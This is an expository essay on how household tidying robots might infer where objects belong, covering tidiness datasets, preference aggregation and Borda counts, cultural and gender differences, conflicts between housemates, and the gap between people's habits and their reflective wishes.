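A designer can avoid surveying people by treating existing rooms as examples of tidiness. In *TIDEE*, Sarch, Fang and colleagues (2022) used the kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms in the simulator AI2-THOR, whose creators had already placed every object. They treated these positions as tidy and made a mess by dropping objects in random places or pushing them in random directions. From 20 training houses, their system learned to recognise displaced objects and to predict what kind of receptacle each one belonged on.

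A room laid out by one designer is a complete arrangement, so its objects at least fit together, whereas Housekeep's participants judged each object separately. But the room gives only one position for each object, so it can't show how much people disagree. If the designer put the alarm clock on the desk, the desk counts as correct. A user can correct such a default with an instruction. Sarch and colleagues trained their system further on a sentence describing an alarm clock on a desk as out of place. In three test rooms, its estimated probability that such a clock was out of place rose from about 0.1 to between 0.62 and 0.76.

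Five people compared TIDEE's placements with alternatives and chose the more plausible one. They preferred TIDEE's placement to the messy one 92% of the time, but to the designers' original only 34% of the time. They preferred it 54% of the time to a much simpler default, the most common receptacle for that kind of object in the training houses. With so few judges, this is weak evidence that the more elaborate default is worth the added complexity.

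Sarch and colleagues acknowledge that random mess may not resemble the mess people make. When a physics engine throws an object across a room, the object lands there for no reason, but Ana's letter is against the fruit bowl as a reminder. A detector trained on random mess has had no examples of useful mess, so it would probably treat the letter as misplaced.

### How much two layouts have in common

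A default can be right for many homes only if people arrange their homes alike. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, the average Jaccard index between two people's layouts was 0.27. If Ana and Clara each place four objects and agree only about the mug and the kettle, their layouts contain six different object–place pairs and share two of them, so the index is 2/6, or 0.33. The average was 0.33 in kitchens, where two people agreed on about half of the objects, and 0.22 in living rooms, where they agreed on about 36%.

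A good default should match people's choices more often than copying a random stranger would. If a share p₁ of people keep an object in one place, p₂ in another, and so on, two random people agree with probability p₁² + p₂² + …, while a default that uses the most popular place is right for the largest share. With shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, two people agree 44% of the time and the default is right for 60% of people. The largest share always lies between the sum of the squares and the square root of that sum, so the best possible default would match between about 50% and 71% of a person's placements in the kitchen, and between 36% and 60% in the living room. These ranges are rough because they rely on averages of the index, but they suggest that any single default would put at least three in ten kitchen objects in a different place than the person would.

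Some of these people might still accept the default if they saw it, but the study gives weak evidence that many would not. When everyone started from the same existing layout, their final layouts differed from one another about as much as when they started from scratch. However, the starting layouts may have been poor, and one participant said the kitchen's was not functional.

### When majorities contradict one another

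Homes have different shelves, so a designer may prefer to pool judgements about which objects belong together. Suppose three people sort tea, coffee and sugar. Person 1 keeps all three together, person 2 keeps only tea and coffee together, and person 3 keeps only coffee and sugar together.

| Keep together? | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea and coffee | yes | yes | no | yes |
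| Coffee and sugar | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Tea and sugar | yes | no | no | no |

No arrangement can satisfy all three majorities, because if the tea is with the coffee and the coffee is with the sugar, then the tea is with the sugar. Each person's own grouping is possible, so the contradiction comes from counting the votes one pair at a time. If each of the three people chose at random from the five possible ways to group three items, the majorities would contradict one another in 18 of the 125 combinations, or about 14%.

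A cleverer voting rule doesn't solve the problem, as Fishburn and Rubinstein (1986), in *Aggregation of equivalence relations*, proved. An equivalence relation is a way of dividing items into groups, so that if a belongs with b and b belongs with c, a belongs with c. Fishburn and Rubinstein imposed two conditions on a rule for pooling such groupings:

- **Independence:** whether the pooled grouping puts tea with coffee depends only on which people put tea with coffee.
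- **Unanimity:** if everyone agrees about a pair, the pooled grouping does the same.

With three or more items, the only rules that meet both conditions and always give a consistent grouping are "conjunctive". A conjunctive rule puts two items together exactly when everyone in a fixed set of people does. The grouping is always consistent because if all of these people keep tea with coffee and coffee with sugar, they must all keep tea with sugar.

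Choosing the set is difficult. If it contains only person 1, the default is a copy of person 1's kitchen. If it contains all three people, every item ends up on its own, since at least one person objects to each pair. Larger sets agree on even fewer pairs. If each member has a 90% chance of putting two items together, independently of the others, ten members will all do so 35% of the time and a hundred almost never. To group more than a few items, a designer would have to ignore nearly everyone. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) adds that if the rule must also avoid trivial results, such as keeping every item apart, it can only copy one person.

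Allowing a rule to contradict itself occasionally gives a designer little extra freedom when people's groupings are independent random draws from a distribution that treats all items alike. *Classification aggregation* (Filmus, 2026) proves that, under these conditions, a pair-by-pair rule that is almost always consistent must be close to a conjunctive one, unless it nearly always separates some pair. Real kitchens don't meet these conditions, since most people probably keep tea near coffee and hardly anyone keeps sugar with bleach. Majority votes may therefore seldom contradict one another in practice.

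The solution is to give up independence and consider all the pairs at once. The clustering step in Abdo and colleagues' collaborative filtering does this when it divides objects into groups. A designer could also choose the grouping that overrules the fewest votes, but in the example the three people's own groupings tie at four overruled votes each, so the designer would still have to choose among them.

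Voting on places instead of pairs avoids this contradiction but can produce another when space is short. For example, a small shelf by the kettle might hold only two items. Person 1 would put tea and coffee there, person 2 coffee and sugar, and person 3 tea and sugar. Each item gets two of the three votes, so majority voting assigns all three to the shelf, which is one more than it can hold.

Accepting several places for each object gives a designer more rules to choose from, but the choice can still be narrow. *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (Fioravanti, Kurata and Stamatis, 2026) studies rules for sorting objects into categories when every object must receive a category and no category may stay empty. If each object can have only one category, independence and unanimity again leave only rules that copy one person. Allowing several categories makes other rules possible.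 But if every accepted category must have at least one supporter whose answers alone are enough to secure it, and the rule treats everyone equally, then it has to accept every category that anyone proposes. For a medicine box, that would include the counter and the drawer. Housekeep instead requires six supporters, which leaves some objects with no accepted place.

### What a model learns from comparisons

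Many models learn from comparisons, in which people see two options and choose one. The developers of chatbots commonly train them this way. The model gives each option a score u and assumes that

P(a chosen over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

This works well if everyone has the same preferences and sometimes makes mistakes, but less well if the answers depend on something the model has no information about, such as whether the person has small children. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information "hidden context". They proved that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the learned scores rank the options by their *Borda count*, a rule from the study of elections. An option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. (Their formula also includes a tie between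 each option and itself, which does not change the order.) The proof uses the fact that the best-fitting model predicts the actual number of wins for each option, apart from a small correction, so an option with more wins must have a higher score.

Suppose 60% of households have no small children and 40% do, and the households value three places for a medicine box as follows.

| Place | Value without small children | Value with small children | Average value | Borda count, first two places only | Borda count, all three places |
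|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | **0.6** | 0.6 |
| Latched cupboard | 2 | 10 | **5.2** | 0.4 | **0.7** |
| Bathroom cabinet | 1 | 5 | 2.6 | – | 0.2 |

If researchers ask only about the counter and the latched cupboard, the counter wins 60% of the comparisons and becomes the default. The cupboard has nearly three times the average value, but each household's answer counts equally, however much the household cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users are well off and would rather read about things other than grants for low-income students, so training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, and the few students who need them lose a great deal.

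If the researchers also ask about the bathroom cabinet, the latched cupboard becomes the default, because it beats the bathroom cabinet in every comparison and its average rises to (0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.7. The result changes even though the bathroom cabinet is nobody's first choice. In a real survey, the outcome could depend on how many drawers happened to be in the picture. Housekeep's rule is safer in this respect, because adding a receptacle to the list does not change the votes for the others unless participants change their minds.

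Borda counts also give people a reason to misreport their preferences. The households without small children could make the counter the default again by falsely ranking the latched cupboard last, which would lower its count to 0.4. Paid strangers have little reason to do this because the robot will not tidy their homes.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every option, the learned ranking usually matches the average values. That condition may roughly hold for places to keep a mug, but it fails for a medicine box, because having a small child makes the counter a worse place and the latched cupboard a better one. In general, no method can recover the average values from comparisons alone, since a comparison shows which option someone prefers but not by how much.

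Siththaranjan and colleagues' partial remedy is to learn a range of scores for each option, which is wide when people with different hidden contexts disagree. They tested it on chatbot responses that some raters had compared for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. In one version of the method, differences between the responses explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% and 77% when the model learned from only one kind of rating. The low figure was a sign that the data mixed different standards. They then had the model judge each response by the bottom 1% of its range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary model scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best model using this cautious rule. The cautious model was 66% accurate at judging helpfulness, against 68% for the ordinary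 model.

For the medicine box, the same caution would favour the latched cupboard, since even the households that like it least give it a value of 2. The cupboard is also safer when the robot does not know whether a child lives in the home. It would be somewhat inconvenient for the 60% of households that would rather have the box on the counter.

### Mixing the default with a personal prediction

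Strangers are a better guide to where someone keeps a toothbrush than to where they keep a notebook. PerSim, the method in *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, uses this difference to decide how much weight to give a default. The researchers asked 200 people about 15 everyday objects. For each object, participants reported which rooms it was in, what was near it and how fixed its place was, from 1 (random) to 5 (fixed). The average of these last answers is the object's rigidity, ρ. PerSim estimates the probability that an object is in room r as

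p(r) = α × personal prediction + (1 − α) × population prediction

α = (4.3 − ρ) / (4.3 − 3.8), with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1

Toothbrushes, dish soap, pillows and blankets have a rigidity of at least 4.3, so PerSim uses only the population prediction for them. Phones, water bottles and notebooks have a rigidity of 3.8 or below, so PerSim uses only the personal prediction. It mixes the two predictions for the other eight objects, including mugs and keys. For example, if a mug's rigidity is 4.1, the weight on the personal prediction is α = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. If the population prediction puts 20% of mugs in the living room and the personal prediction for Ana is 45%, the mixture is 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.30.

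The personal prediction is based on five personality traits, measured with a ten-item questionnaire, rather than on where the resident has put things. To get enough training data, the researchers trained a language model further on the survey answers and had it generate about 28,000 placements by simulated residents with different traits. On these placements, the trait-based predictions were right about the room for 61% of the least fixed objects, compared with 48% for the population predictions. For the most fixed objects, both were right about 78% of the time. This test favours the trait-based predictions, however, because the language model had used the same traits to generate the placements.

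Human participants, however, usually preferred the population prediction when they compared the two kinds without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, they chose the trait-based prediction in 28% of cases for the most fixed objects and 36% for the least fixed. This fits the researchers' expectation that personality would be more useful for objects that move around. In a simulated search, the mixing formula reduced the effort of finding objects by 7.8% compared with the population prediction, only slightly more than the 7.3% reduction from the trait-based prediction alone.

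The larger limitation for tidying is that PerSim predicts where objects are, so that a robot can find them, and not where they should be. The researchers mention phones that slip between sofa cushions. A robot should look there for a missing phone, but it should not put a phone there when tidying. Similarly, the 0.30 for Ana's mug includes the evenings when she forgot to take it to the kitchen. Rigidity is ambiguous for the same reason. Scissors may move around the house because their owner does not mind where they are, or because they have a proper place and nobody returns them to it. The survey could give the scissors the same rigidity in both cases, although a tidying robot should return them to a particular drawer only in the second.

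A designer could keep the formula and change its inputs. The population prediction could come from people's judgements about where things belong after tidying, as in Housekeep, and the personal prediction from the resident's own tidied shelves. The weight on the personal prediction could depend on how much people disagree about an object's proper place, and it should grow as the robot collects more examples from the home. Strangers disagree about where medicines belong, so the robot would soon rely mainly on what Ana does when she tidies, and would put her medicine box in the drawer.

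## Adjusting the default for culture and for people who share a home

A default built from strangers' judgements depends on which strangers the designer asks. If they all live in one country, a robot may start from that country's habits wherever it works. Even with a suitable default, a robot in Ana and Ben's flat has to serve two adults who may want different things on the same shelf.

### Altars, shoes and bedding

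Some differences between countries are large. Pew Research Center (2024) surveyed 10,390 adults in Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam, mostly about religion, and found that nearly all adults in Vietnam have a home altar, compared with 6% in South Korea and no more than half in each of the other places. A bowl of fruit in front of an altar may be an offering, in which case returning it to the kitchen would be a worse mistake for a robot than putting fruit on the wrong shelf.

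Taking shoes off indoors is the norm in much of Asia, according to Popular Science. Koreans usually do so at the entryway, while some people in parts of China and Taiwan keep their shoes on, according to *Removal of footwear indoors* on Kris Yotam's wiki. In a 2018 poll, 31% of Americans said they always took their shoes off at home, and 87% said they did so at least some of the time. In a 2023 survey by CBS News and YouGov, nearly half of adults under 30 said they would ask guests to remove their shoes, compared with very few of those aged 45 and older. The surveys didn't cover where people store their shoes, but a household that takes them off at the door needs somewhere nearby to put them.

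Bedding can also mislead a robot. Zaino, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa (2022), in *Culture-to-Culture Image Translation*, imagine Yukiko, an 83-year-old Japanese woman who sleeps on a futon on a tatami floor. A camera detects a person lying on the floor, which would normally trigger an alert to her family. The robot's cultural database lists sleeping on the floor as common in traditional Japanese houses, and Yukiko confirms that she is going to bed by asking the robot to switch off the light. Her request is better evidence than the database, because in the same story she had fallen the week before and lain on the floor until morning, and a robot that relied on the database alone might have taken that for sleep.

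Comparable figures are harder to find for food, and for which drawers a family shares and which are private. Kant and colleagues attribute the low agreement about where packaged food goes to people keeping it in cabinets, on shelves, on counters or in the fridge. This shows that people differ, but not whether they differ by country.

### Whose homes are in the data

No benchmark appears to test how well models predict where people in different countries put things, and existing datasets could not easily be reused for this. Ramachandruni and Chernova had only about five people per environment, too few to compare countries no matter where those people live. Everyone who set tables for DegustaBot was in the United States.

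Some researchers treat a small group's choices as universal. For *LLM-enhanced Scene Graph Learning for Household Rearrangement* (2024), "skilled individuals" steered a robot around simulated houses and chose one to five suitable receptacles for each object. The paper says the resulting labels accurately reflect human common sense because the annotators had access to all the information in the scene. But the annotators could not have learned from that information whether the residents keep an altar.

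There also seems to be no published measure of how much the accuracy of placement models differs between regions or between richer and poorer homes, so the size of any bias is unknown. *NormViz* (2026) tests a related ability, whether models that take in images and text can reason about cultures around the world, but a model could recognise an altar in a photograph without knowing where a particular family keeps its incense.

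If a robot leaves shoes by the door in a home where that is the rule, it may be following the rule or merely doing what is usual, so knowing the custom can hide a weakness in following rules. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of social behaviour for household robots, separates the two by reversing the relevant household rules in 11 episodes and changing the scoring to match. It tested seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and in some cases models that had succeeded under the original rules also succeeded under the reversed ones. Frontier models can therefore follow an unusual rule if someone states it, at least some of the time. This is encouraging for households with unusual customs, but it doesn't help with rules that nobody thinks to mention.

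### A national profile as a first guess

The most developed proposal for adapting robots to culture comes from CARESSES, a joint European and Japanese project that began in 2017 to build a robot to assist older people. In *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots*, Bruno, Chong and colleagues (2017) start with information about the user's nation, including Hofstede's dimensions, six scales that score countries from 0 to 100 on traits such as individualism. They add what experts know about the user's cultural group. The robot bases its first guesses on this combined information, then revises them according to what the person says and does.

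In one of their scenarios, the robot meets Mrs Christou, a 75-year-old Greek Cypriot who moved to Britain at 20. The profile suggests that she expects some deference to age, so the robot asks whether she would prefer to be called Kyria Maria. She says yes. With Mrs Smith, an English former schoolteacher, the robot assumes from her career, rather than her nationality, that she can use a touchscreen.

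One objection is that this builds stereotypes into a machine. A national average is a poor guide to one person, and Mrs Christou has spent 55 years outside the country the robot associates her with. Bruno and colleagues reply that a culturally competent robot must also account for how general characteristics vary between individuals. They add that a nation can have a cultural identity without being uniform. On this view, the robot's initial guess about a person would be a stereotype only if the robot could not revise it.

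The reply works if evidence about the person quickly outweighs the profile. Suppose a robot finds fruit beside incense on a shelf, and that this happens in half of homes with an altar and 1% of homes without one. Starting from South Korea's 6%, the probability that the shelf is an altar becomes

(0.06 × 0.5) / (0.06 × 0.5 + 0.94 × 0.01) = 0.76

Starting from 97%, a plausible figure for Vietnam, the probability would be above 0.999. A single look at the shelf raises the Korean estimate most of the way to that figure, and in both countries the robot should leave the fruit alone. Without such evidence, the estimate depends entirely on the profile, which is a poor guide for people whose background differs from that of most people around them. Pew Research Center (2023) found that about 36% of Asian Americans have an altar, shrine or religious symbol that they use for worship at home, so assuming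 either answer from a family's ancestry would be wrong for many of them.

The order of events also matters. Mrs Christou's robot hugs her before it asks about her name or anything else. She hugs it back, which is to be expected because experts wrote the scenario to illustrate the idea. Someone who disliked being hugged could correct the robot only afterwards. When tidying, it is safer for a robot to treat a profile as a reason to ask a question or leave something in place than as a reason to move it.

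### The same room, with a different name on it

People also bring expectations about gender to a room. Thébaud, Kornrich and Ruppanner (2021), in *Good Housekeeping, Great Expectations*, tested whether men and women perceive mess differently and whether people judge them differently for it. They describe the design for general readers in *Men do see the mess* (2019). In the study, 327 men and 295 women each looked at one photograph of a small living room and kitchen, either cluttered or fairly tidy. The researchers told some that the room was John's and others that it was Jennifer's.

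Men and women gave the same room similar ratings for messiness and for how urgently it needed cleaning. But participants judged the tidy room less clean when it was described as Jennifer's rather than John's, and expected visitors to disapprove of it more. The name had smaller and less consistent effects for the cluttered room, where participants rated John's character worse than Jennifer's. The researchers attribute this to the stereotype that men are lazy. Participants also gave Jennifer more of the responsibility for housework, especially when they imagined her as a married parent with a full-time job.

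A larger study reproduced only part of this. In *Beyond Text*, Pessin and Munger (2026) had 2,994 people in the United States each judge five AI-generated rooms, shown next to a picture of the occupant. The occupant's gender did not detectably affect how messy the room seemed or how harshly respondents expected a visitor to judge it, but respondents still assigned women more responsibility for cleaning. That gap was about a quarter as large as the effect of having a full-time job, and it came mostly from couples in which both partners worked full time.

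Pessin and Munger suggest that the pictures, or the number of details that varied at once, weakened the effect of gender on the first two judgements. Their tidy rooms may also have left little to criticise, whoever lived there, because they scored an average of only 2.9 out of 100 for messiness. Thébaud and colleagues found the stricter standard mainly in a room that was only relatively clean. The unequal responsibility appears in both studies, so it is the safer conclusion.

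Some of it may reflect guesses about people's jobs. In *Housework as a Woman's Job?* (Auspurg and Düval, 2024), about 1,200 people in Germany rated how hypothetical couples should divide housework, and details of each partner's position in the labour market could override stereotyped assumptions. But such guesses cannot be the whole explanation, because Pessin and Munger stated both partners' employment before asking who was responsible.

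These findings make it harder for a robot to infer what people want from what they do. Thébaud and colleagues suggest that one possible reason many women rush to clean before unexpected visits is fear of how others will perceive a mess. If that is why Ana sweeps the medicine box into the drawer, a robot that copies her has learned more about what she expects guests to think of her than about where she wants her tablets.

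Pessin and Munger's respondents rated mess made by children as worse than mess made by adults, at 81 versus 77 out of 100, but expected visitors to mind it less. A model trained only to score how messy a room looks would rank a half-finished school project as the most urgent thing to tidy in the flat, even though people would excuse it more readily than a pile of the parents' clothes.

### Seeing a task in a crumb

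McClelland and Sliwa (2022), in *Gendered affordance perception and unequal domestic labour*, offer a philosophical explanation of why one partner does more housework. An affordance is a possibility for action that a person perceives in an object, such as drinking from a cup. They argue that upbringing and social norms make women more likely to perceive affordances for housework. For example, a man and a woman may both see crumbs on a counter, but the woman is more likely to see the counter as something to wipe.

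The hypothesis is meant to explain why women do more of the work and why men underestimate the difference. It holds that women feel the pull of the work more often, and that someone who never saw the counter as needing a wipe is less likely to notice that somebody has wiped it. University of Cambridge's *Wiping down the countertop* quotes Sliwa on what this means for women, who either do the extra work or use up attention resisting the pull.

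The photograph experiment seems to count against this, because men and women agreed on how urgently the room needed cleaning. McClelland and Sliwa could reasonably reply that a person asked to rate a room has to look for what needs doing, whereas their claim is about what people notice when nobody has asked. They accept that a man can work out by thinking what he doesn't see at a glance. But this reply also means the experiment cannot confirm their view, and a direct test would have to measure what people notice unprompted.

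They do not treat the difference as an excuse. In an article for The Conversation, they imagine Jack telling Jill that he doesn't see the dishes as needing a wash, and Jill replying that this is what he needs to work on. They argue that practice can change perception, so Jack could look for crumbs each time he waits for the kettle.

If they are right, a robot should interpret Ben's inaction carefully. He may be content with the mug on the floor, or he may not have noticed it. The household's examples will also come mostly from whoever tidies. If Ana makes nine out of ten of the placements a robot observes, the "family's" preference vector is mainly hers. Counting placements can't show whether her standards would persist if the work were divided more fairly.

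### Five ways to settle the teapot

Ben wants the teapot on the open shelf by the stove. Ana wants the space for a pan she uses every day. Both preferences are clear, so better predictions won't help, and the robot needs a rule for choosing between them.

| Rule | What happens to the teapot | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate zones | Ben gets one shelf and keeps the teapot on it | Nobody can divide the floor or the table so neatly |
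| Taking turns | Ben's choice holds this month and Ana's the next | Things keep moving, so nobody remembers where they are |
| Majority | The child has the casting vote | A vote counts a mild preference as much as a strong one |
| Veto for the person affected | Ben owns the teapot, so it stays | Ana cooks there, so she is affected too |
| Weighing arguments | The option with the stronger reasons wins | Someone has to decide how strong each reason is |

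Taking turns works better when people alternate between disputes instead of reversing the same one each month. Suppose Ben's concern about where the teapot goes is 9 out of 10 and his concern about the shoes is 2, while Ana's figures are 3 and 8. If each picks one dispute to decide, Ben will take the teapot and Ana the shoes. A vote would tie on both. Majority rule doesn't account for how strongly people feel, and neither does the Borda count that models learn from comparisons, but two adults sharing a flat can easily find out who cares more, as long as neither exaggerates.

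A veto depends on who counts as affected. The case for one is strongest for personal things, such as a diary or the contents of a bedside drawer, because the owner has much more at stake than anyone else. It is weaker for a shared shelf. If everyone who uses the kitchen could block any change to it, any one of them could keep the present arrangement, even if Ana never agreed to it.

### Weighing the reasons

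The fifth rule has a precise version. Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, developed a method for robots whose users want incompatible things. It represents each option and each reason as an argument with a base score between 0 and 1. Reasons can support or attack the options, or one another. All the options start with the same score, and the method then calculates a final strength for each argument. For an argument with base score b,

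E = total strength of its supporters − total strength of its attackers

If E is above 0, strength = b + (1 − b) × E² / (1 + E²)

Otherwise, strength = b − b × E² / (1 + E²)

More support therefore raises the strength towards 1, and more opposition lowers it towards 0. The robot chooses the strongest option, and if there is a tie it can ask the users for more information.

Their example is a robot that tests older people for frailty. The caregiver wants to repeat a test that went wrong, for two reasons: the robot sometimes measures badly, and patients deserve a second chance. The patient does not want to repeat it because they are short of time. Every argument has a base score of 0.5. Each reason supports one option and attacks the other, so for repeating the test E = 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. Then E² / (1 + E²) = 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2, and the strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The strength of not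 repeating is 0.4, so the robot will repeat tests that go wrong.

The patient then loses balance while standing with feet together. This supports a new argument, that there is a risk of falling, and raises its strength from 0.5 to 0.6. The new argument attacks repeating, so E falls to 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Repeating now has a strength of 0.495 and not repeating has 0.505, so the decision changes. This happens without retraining a model, and anyone who objects can see which argument changed the decision.

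Ana and Ben's quarrel has the same form as the first step. If Ana gives two reasons for moving the teapot and Ben gives one for leaving it, the teapot moves, by 0.6 to 0.4. But Ben could force a tie by splitting his reason in two, saying that he likes looking at the teapot and that it cheers up the kitchen. With a third version of the same point, he would win and the teapot would stay. The method favors people who are good at coming up with reasons, and Ana may have less time to think of them if she is also doing the tidying.

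Different base scores could correct for this, but someone has to set them. Civit and colleagues warn that giving more weight to a caregiver's expertise could override the patient's autonomy, and they propose a safety layer to detect users who manipulate the result. They calculated the method's decisions for every combination of arguments but did not test whether patients and caregivers accepted them. When the caregiver wanted to repeat a test and the patient didn't, the result was not to repeat it in 83.2% of 262,144 combinations. Without the arguments about falling, the share was 49.5%. The 83.2% figure depends heavily on the researchers' setup, because any of four warning signs activates the risk of falling, so that risk is present in 15 out of 16 combinations. It might be much rarer in a real clinic.

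The formula also weighs danger like any other reason. In 11.7% of the combinations with a risk of falling, the method still selected repeating the test. Suppose Ana and Ben think of five reasons to leave the medicine box on the counter, each with a score of 0.5, and the only reason against is that the child can reach it. Even if that reason has the maximum score of 1, E for the counter is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives it a strength of about 0.85, so five small conveniences outweigh the child's safety. A designer could avoid this by removing dangerous places from the list of options before anyone gives reasons.

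### What robots choose when values conflict

A robot's planning model may already favour some values over others. *ROBOT VALUES* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tests which ones, using a benchmark of 8,707 household scenes. In one scene, a robot is sorting things from a storage area into bins for donation or disposal, and the owner has stopped to look through a box of mementos. The robot could carry on, wait or ask, and each choice favours a different value.

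To create the scenes, the researchers drew profiles of real respondents in 64 countries from the World Values Survey. Language models turned each profile into a household situation with several possible actions, wrote first-person reactions for the people involved, and identified the value each action prioritized. An image generator then produced the robot's view of the scene. Automatic checks and a manual review of the images reduced 16,000 candidates to the final set. Because the homes are invented, a scene based on a 53-year-old woman in urban Libya shows what language models and an image generator associate with that description. The scenes are therefore weak evidence of how people in those countries live.

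Han and colleagues tested ten models used in robotics. By default, the models tended to favour safety and accommodating people's routines, and to neglect privacy and the protection of sensitive information. Neglecting privacy is a problem in a robot that opens people's drawers, although the preference for safety is welcome when it handles medicines.

The researchers then told the models which value to put first. The models chose a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time when this was the value they already favoured in that scene, but only 13% to 25% of the time when it was a different one. Random choice would have scored about 20%, so telling a model to put a different value first had almost no useful effect. Many failures occurred even when the model could correctly identify which value an action served.

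The models whose names give their sizes all had between two and eight billion parameters, which is small by late-2026 standards. The successes in *LUDIUS* suggest that frontier models are better at following a household's stated wishes, although the two benchmarks are too different to compare directly. After Han and colleagues trained one of the smallest models on part of the benchmark, its score on the conflicting cases rose from 18% to 78%. But the test scenes came from the same process as the training scenes, so the improvement may be smaller in a real flat.

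### The child, the guest and whoever tidies

Ana and Ben could settle every dispute between them and still choose badly for the child. Adults can outvote a child, and keeping the medicine box on Ana's side of the kitchen doesn't stop the child from walking there. If the parents took turns choosing where the box goes, it would be safe only every other month. To protect the child, the robot needs a fixed limit on where dangerous things can go, which neither parent can waive for convenience. A veto suits the school project better. The child made it and knows whether the pieces are in order, so the robot should need the child's permission to move it, unless it is blocking the cooker.

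Guests are usually absent when a household makes its rules, and hosts and guests may each wait for the other to decide. In a poll of 1,000 Americans, YouGov found that 55% would do whatever their host preferred about shoes, while 59% said that their own guests should do whatever was most comfortable. If hosts and guests were paired at random, both would defer to each other about a third of the time (0.55 × 0.59). A robot also cannot infer the rule for guests from the hosts' own behavior. Only 26% of people who always take off their own shoes at home expect guests to do the same, according to YouGov's *A third of hosts who always take off their own shoes*. The hosts should therefore tell the robot what applies to visitors. Nearly all Americans in the CBS News survey considered a request to remove shoes reasonable, so stating the rule is unlikely to offend anyone. A guest's bag belongs to someone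 who has not agreed to the household's rules. Giving the owner a veto would keep the robot from unpacking it. Relying on the models' defaults would be unwise, because the models in RobotValues neglected privacy.

In a shared home, the person who tidies is the hardest to protect. If Ben likes to leave his tools on the table and Ana puts them away each night, a vote would give their wishes equal weight without accounting for her work. Separate zones help, as long as each person clears their own. Giving the final say to whoever does the work would also make Ben live with the consequences of his habits, but it could reinforce the idea that tidying is Ana's job. A robot that carries the tools would remove much of the physical work, but the same person would still have to notice what needs doing. If the robot sends Ana every question about where things go because she is the one who answers, she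 will still be managing the flat, so it could send half of them to Ben.

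## Checking predictions against what people would endorse on reflection

Ana drinks her coffee at a desk in the living room, and nine evenings in ten the mug is still there. When Ben asks where it belongs, she says in the kitchen. A model that always predicts the desk has a placement accuracy of 90% for the mug, but a robot that tidied by its predictions would put the mug in the wrong place every time. Choosing by accuracy would favor this model over one that always predicts the kitchen, which would score 10%, even though a robot that followed the second model would put the mug where Ana says she wants it.

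More evidence of the same kind would not help. Many methods that infer wants from behaviour assume that people are Boltzmann-rational. If U is the value of a place to Ana and β is how reliably she acts on her preferences, her record with the mug implies that

β × (U(desk) − U(kitchen)) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

For any positive β, the robot therefore infers that the desk is the better place, and another hundred evenings would only make it more confident. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that such models treat people's lapses as noise, when many are systematic. If Ana left her mug somewhere different each time, the robot might still infer that she prefers the kitchen. But she always leaves it on the desk, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a robot can't tell a regular lapse from a preference without assumptions about how she makes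 decisions.

### Why things end up where nobody wants them

For several ordinary reasons, a person may leave something somewhere other than where she would want it. Each reason suggests a sign to look for, often that she puts the thing somewhere else when circumstances change.

| Cause | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Ana puts the mug down without thinking when she gets up from the desk | She does it even when she is on her way to the kitchen |
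| Lack of time | Ana rushes from the desk to collect the child from school | The mug goes back to the kitchen at weekends |
| A constraint | The scissors lie on the counter because their drawer is broken | They return to the drawer soon after someone repairs it |
| A need that has passed | A thermometer has been on the bedside table since the child had a fever last winter | Nobody has used it there for months |
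| Visitors' expectations | Ana moves the drying rack into the bedroom before her parents come | The rack is back in the living room the next day |
| Resignation to an unequal share of work | Ana lets the shoes pile up by the door because sorting them would fall to her | She would choose a shoe rack if somebody else kept it in order |

A robot could check some of these signs in records it already has. Suppose it has logged the mug for ten weeks, and Ana took it to the kitchen on seven of the 70 evenings. If all seven were among the 20 weekend evenings, chance would be a poor explanation, since seven random evenings would all fall on weekends only about once in 15,000 times. Lack of time on workdays would then be a more likely explanation than a fixed habit. The model's accuracy would be 90% in either case.

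The robot would have to wait for other signs, such as the repair of the drawer. Some signs are also ambiguous. When Ana moves the drying rack back to the living room, she may prefer it there or may have nowhere better to put it. She may not endorse where she put it during the visit either, if she moved it because people judge a woman's untidy room more strictly than a man's.

Resignation is the hardest cause to detect, because nothing in the flat has to change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them, an idea they take from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. Ana might even say that she doesn't mind the pile of shoes.

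### When the mess is the better guide

A designer who distrusts behaviour can do just as badly by relying on what people say instead. When Ana sees a photograph of the kitchen, she says letters belong in a folder in the bedroom. But she keeps one letter against the fruit bowl as a reminder, and if the robot filed it, she might miss a deadline.

Her answer can be sincere and still be the poorer guide, because a photograph leads her to judge how the room looks and doesn't show what she has to do tomorrow. How people handle clutter is a sign of whether it is useful. She takes the letter out of the kitchen to post it, and if somebody files it first, she gets it out again. An old receipt in the same spot would stay for weeks, and nobody would look for it if it disappeared.

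Ana's answer about the mug may also depend on the time of day. Suppose she was thinking of the evening when she said "in the kitchen", but she has a second coffee from the mug at three o'clock. If a robot took it away at noon, she would have to fetch it back. Anyone who asks her where something belongs should also ask when she wants it there.

### Two selves and a bowl of potato chips

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. They argue that online platforms can misread their users in the same way, even when their only goal is to make users happy.

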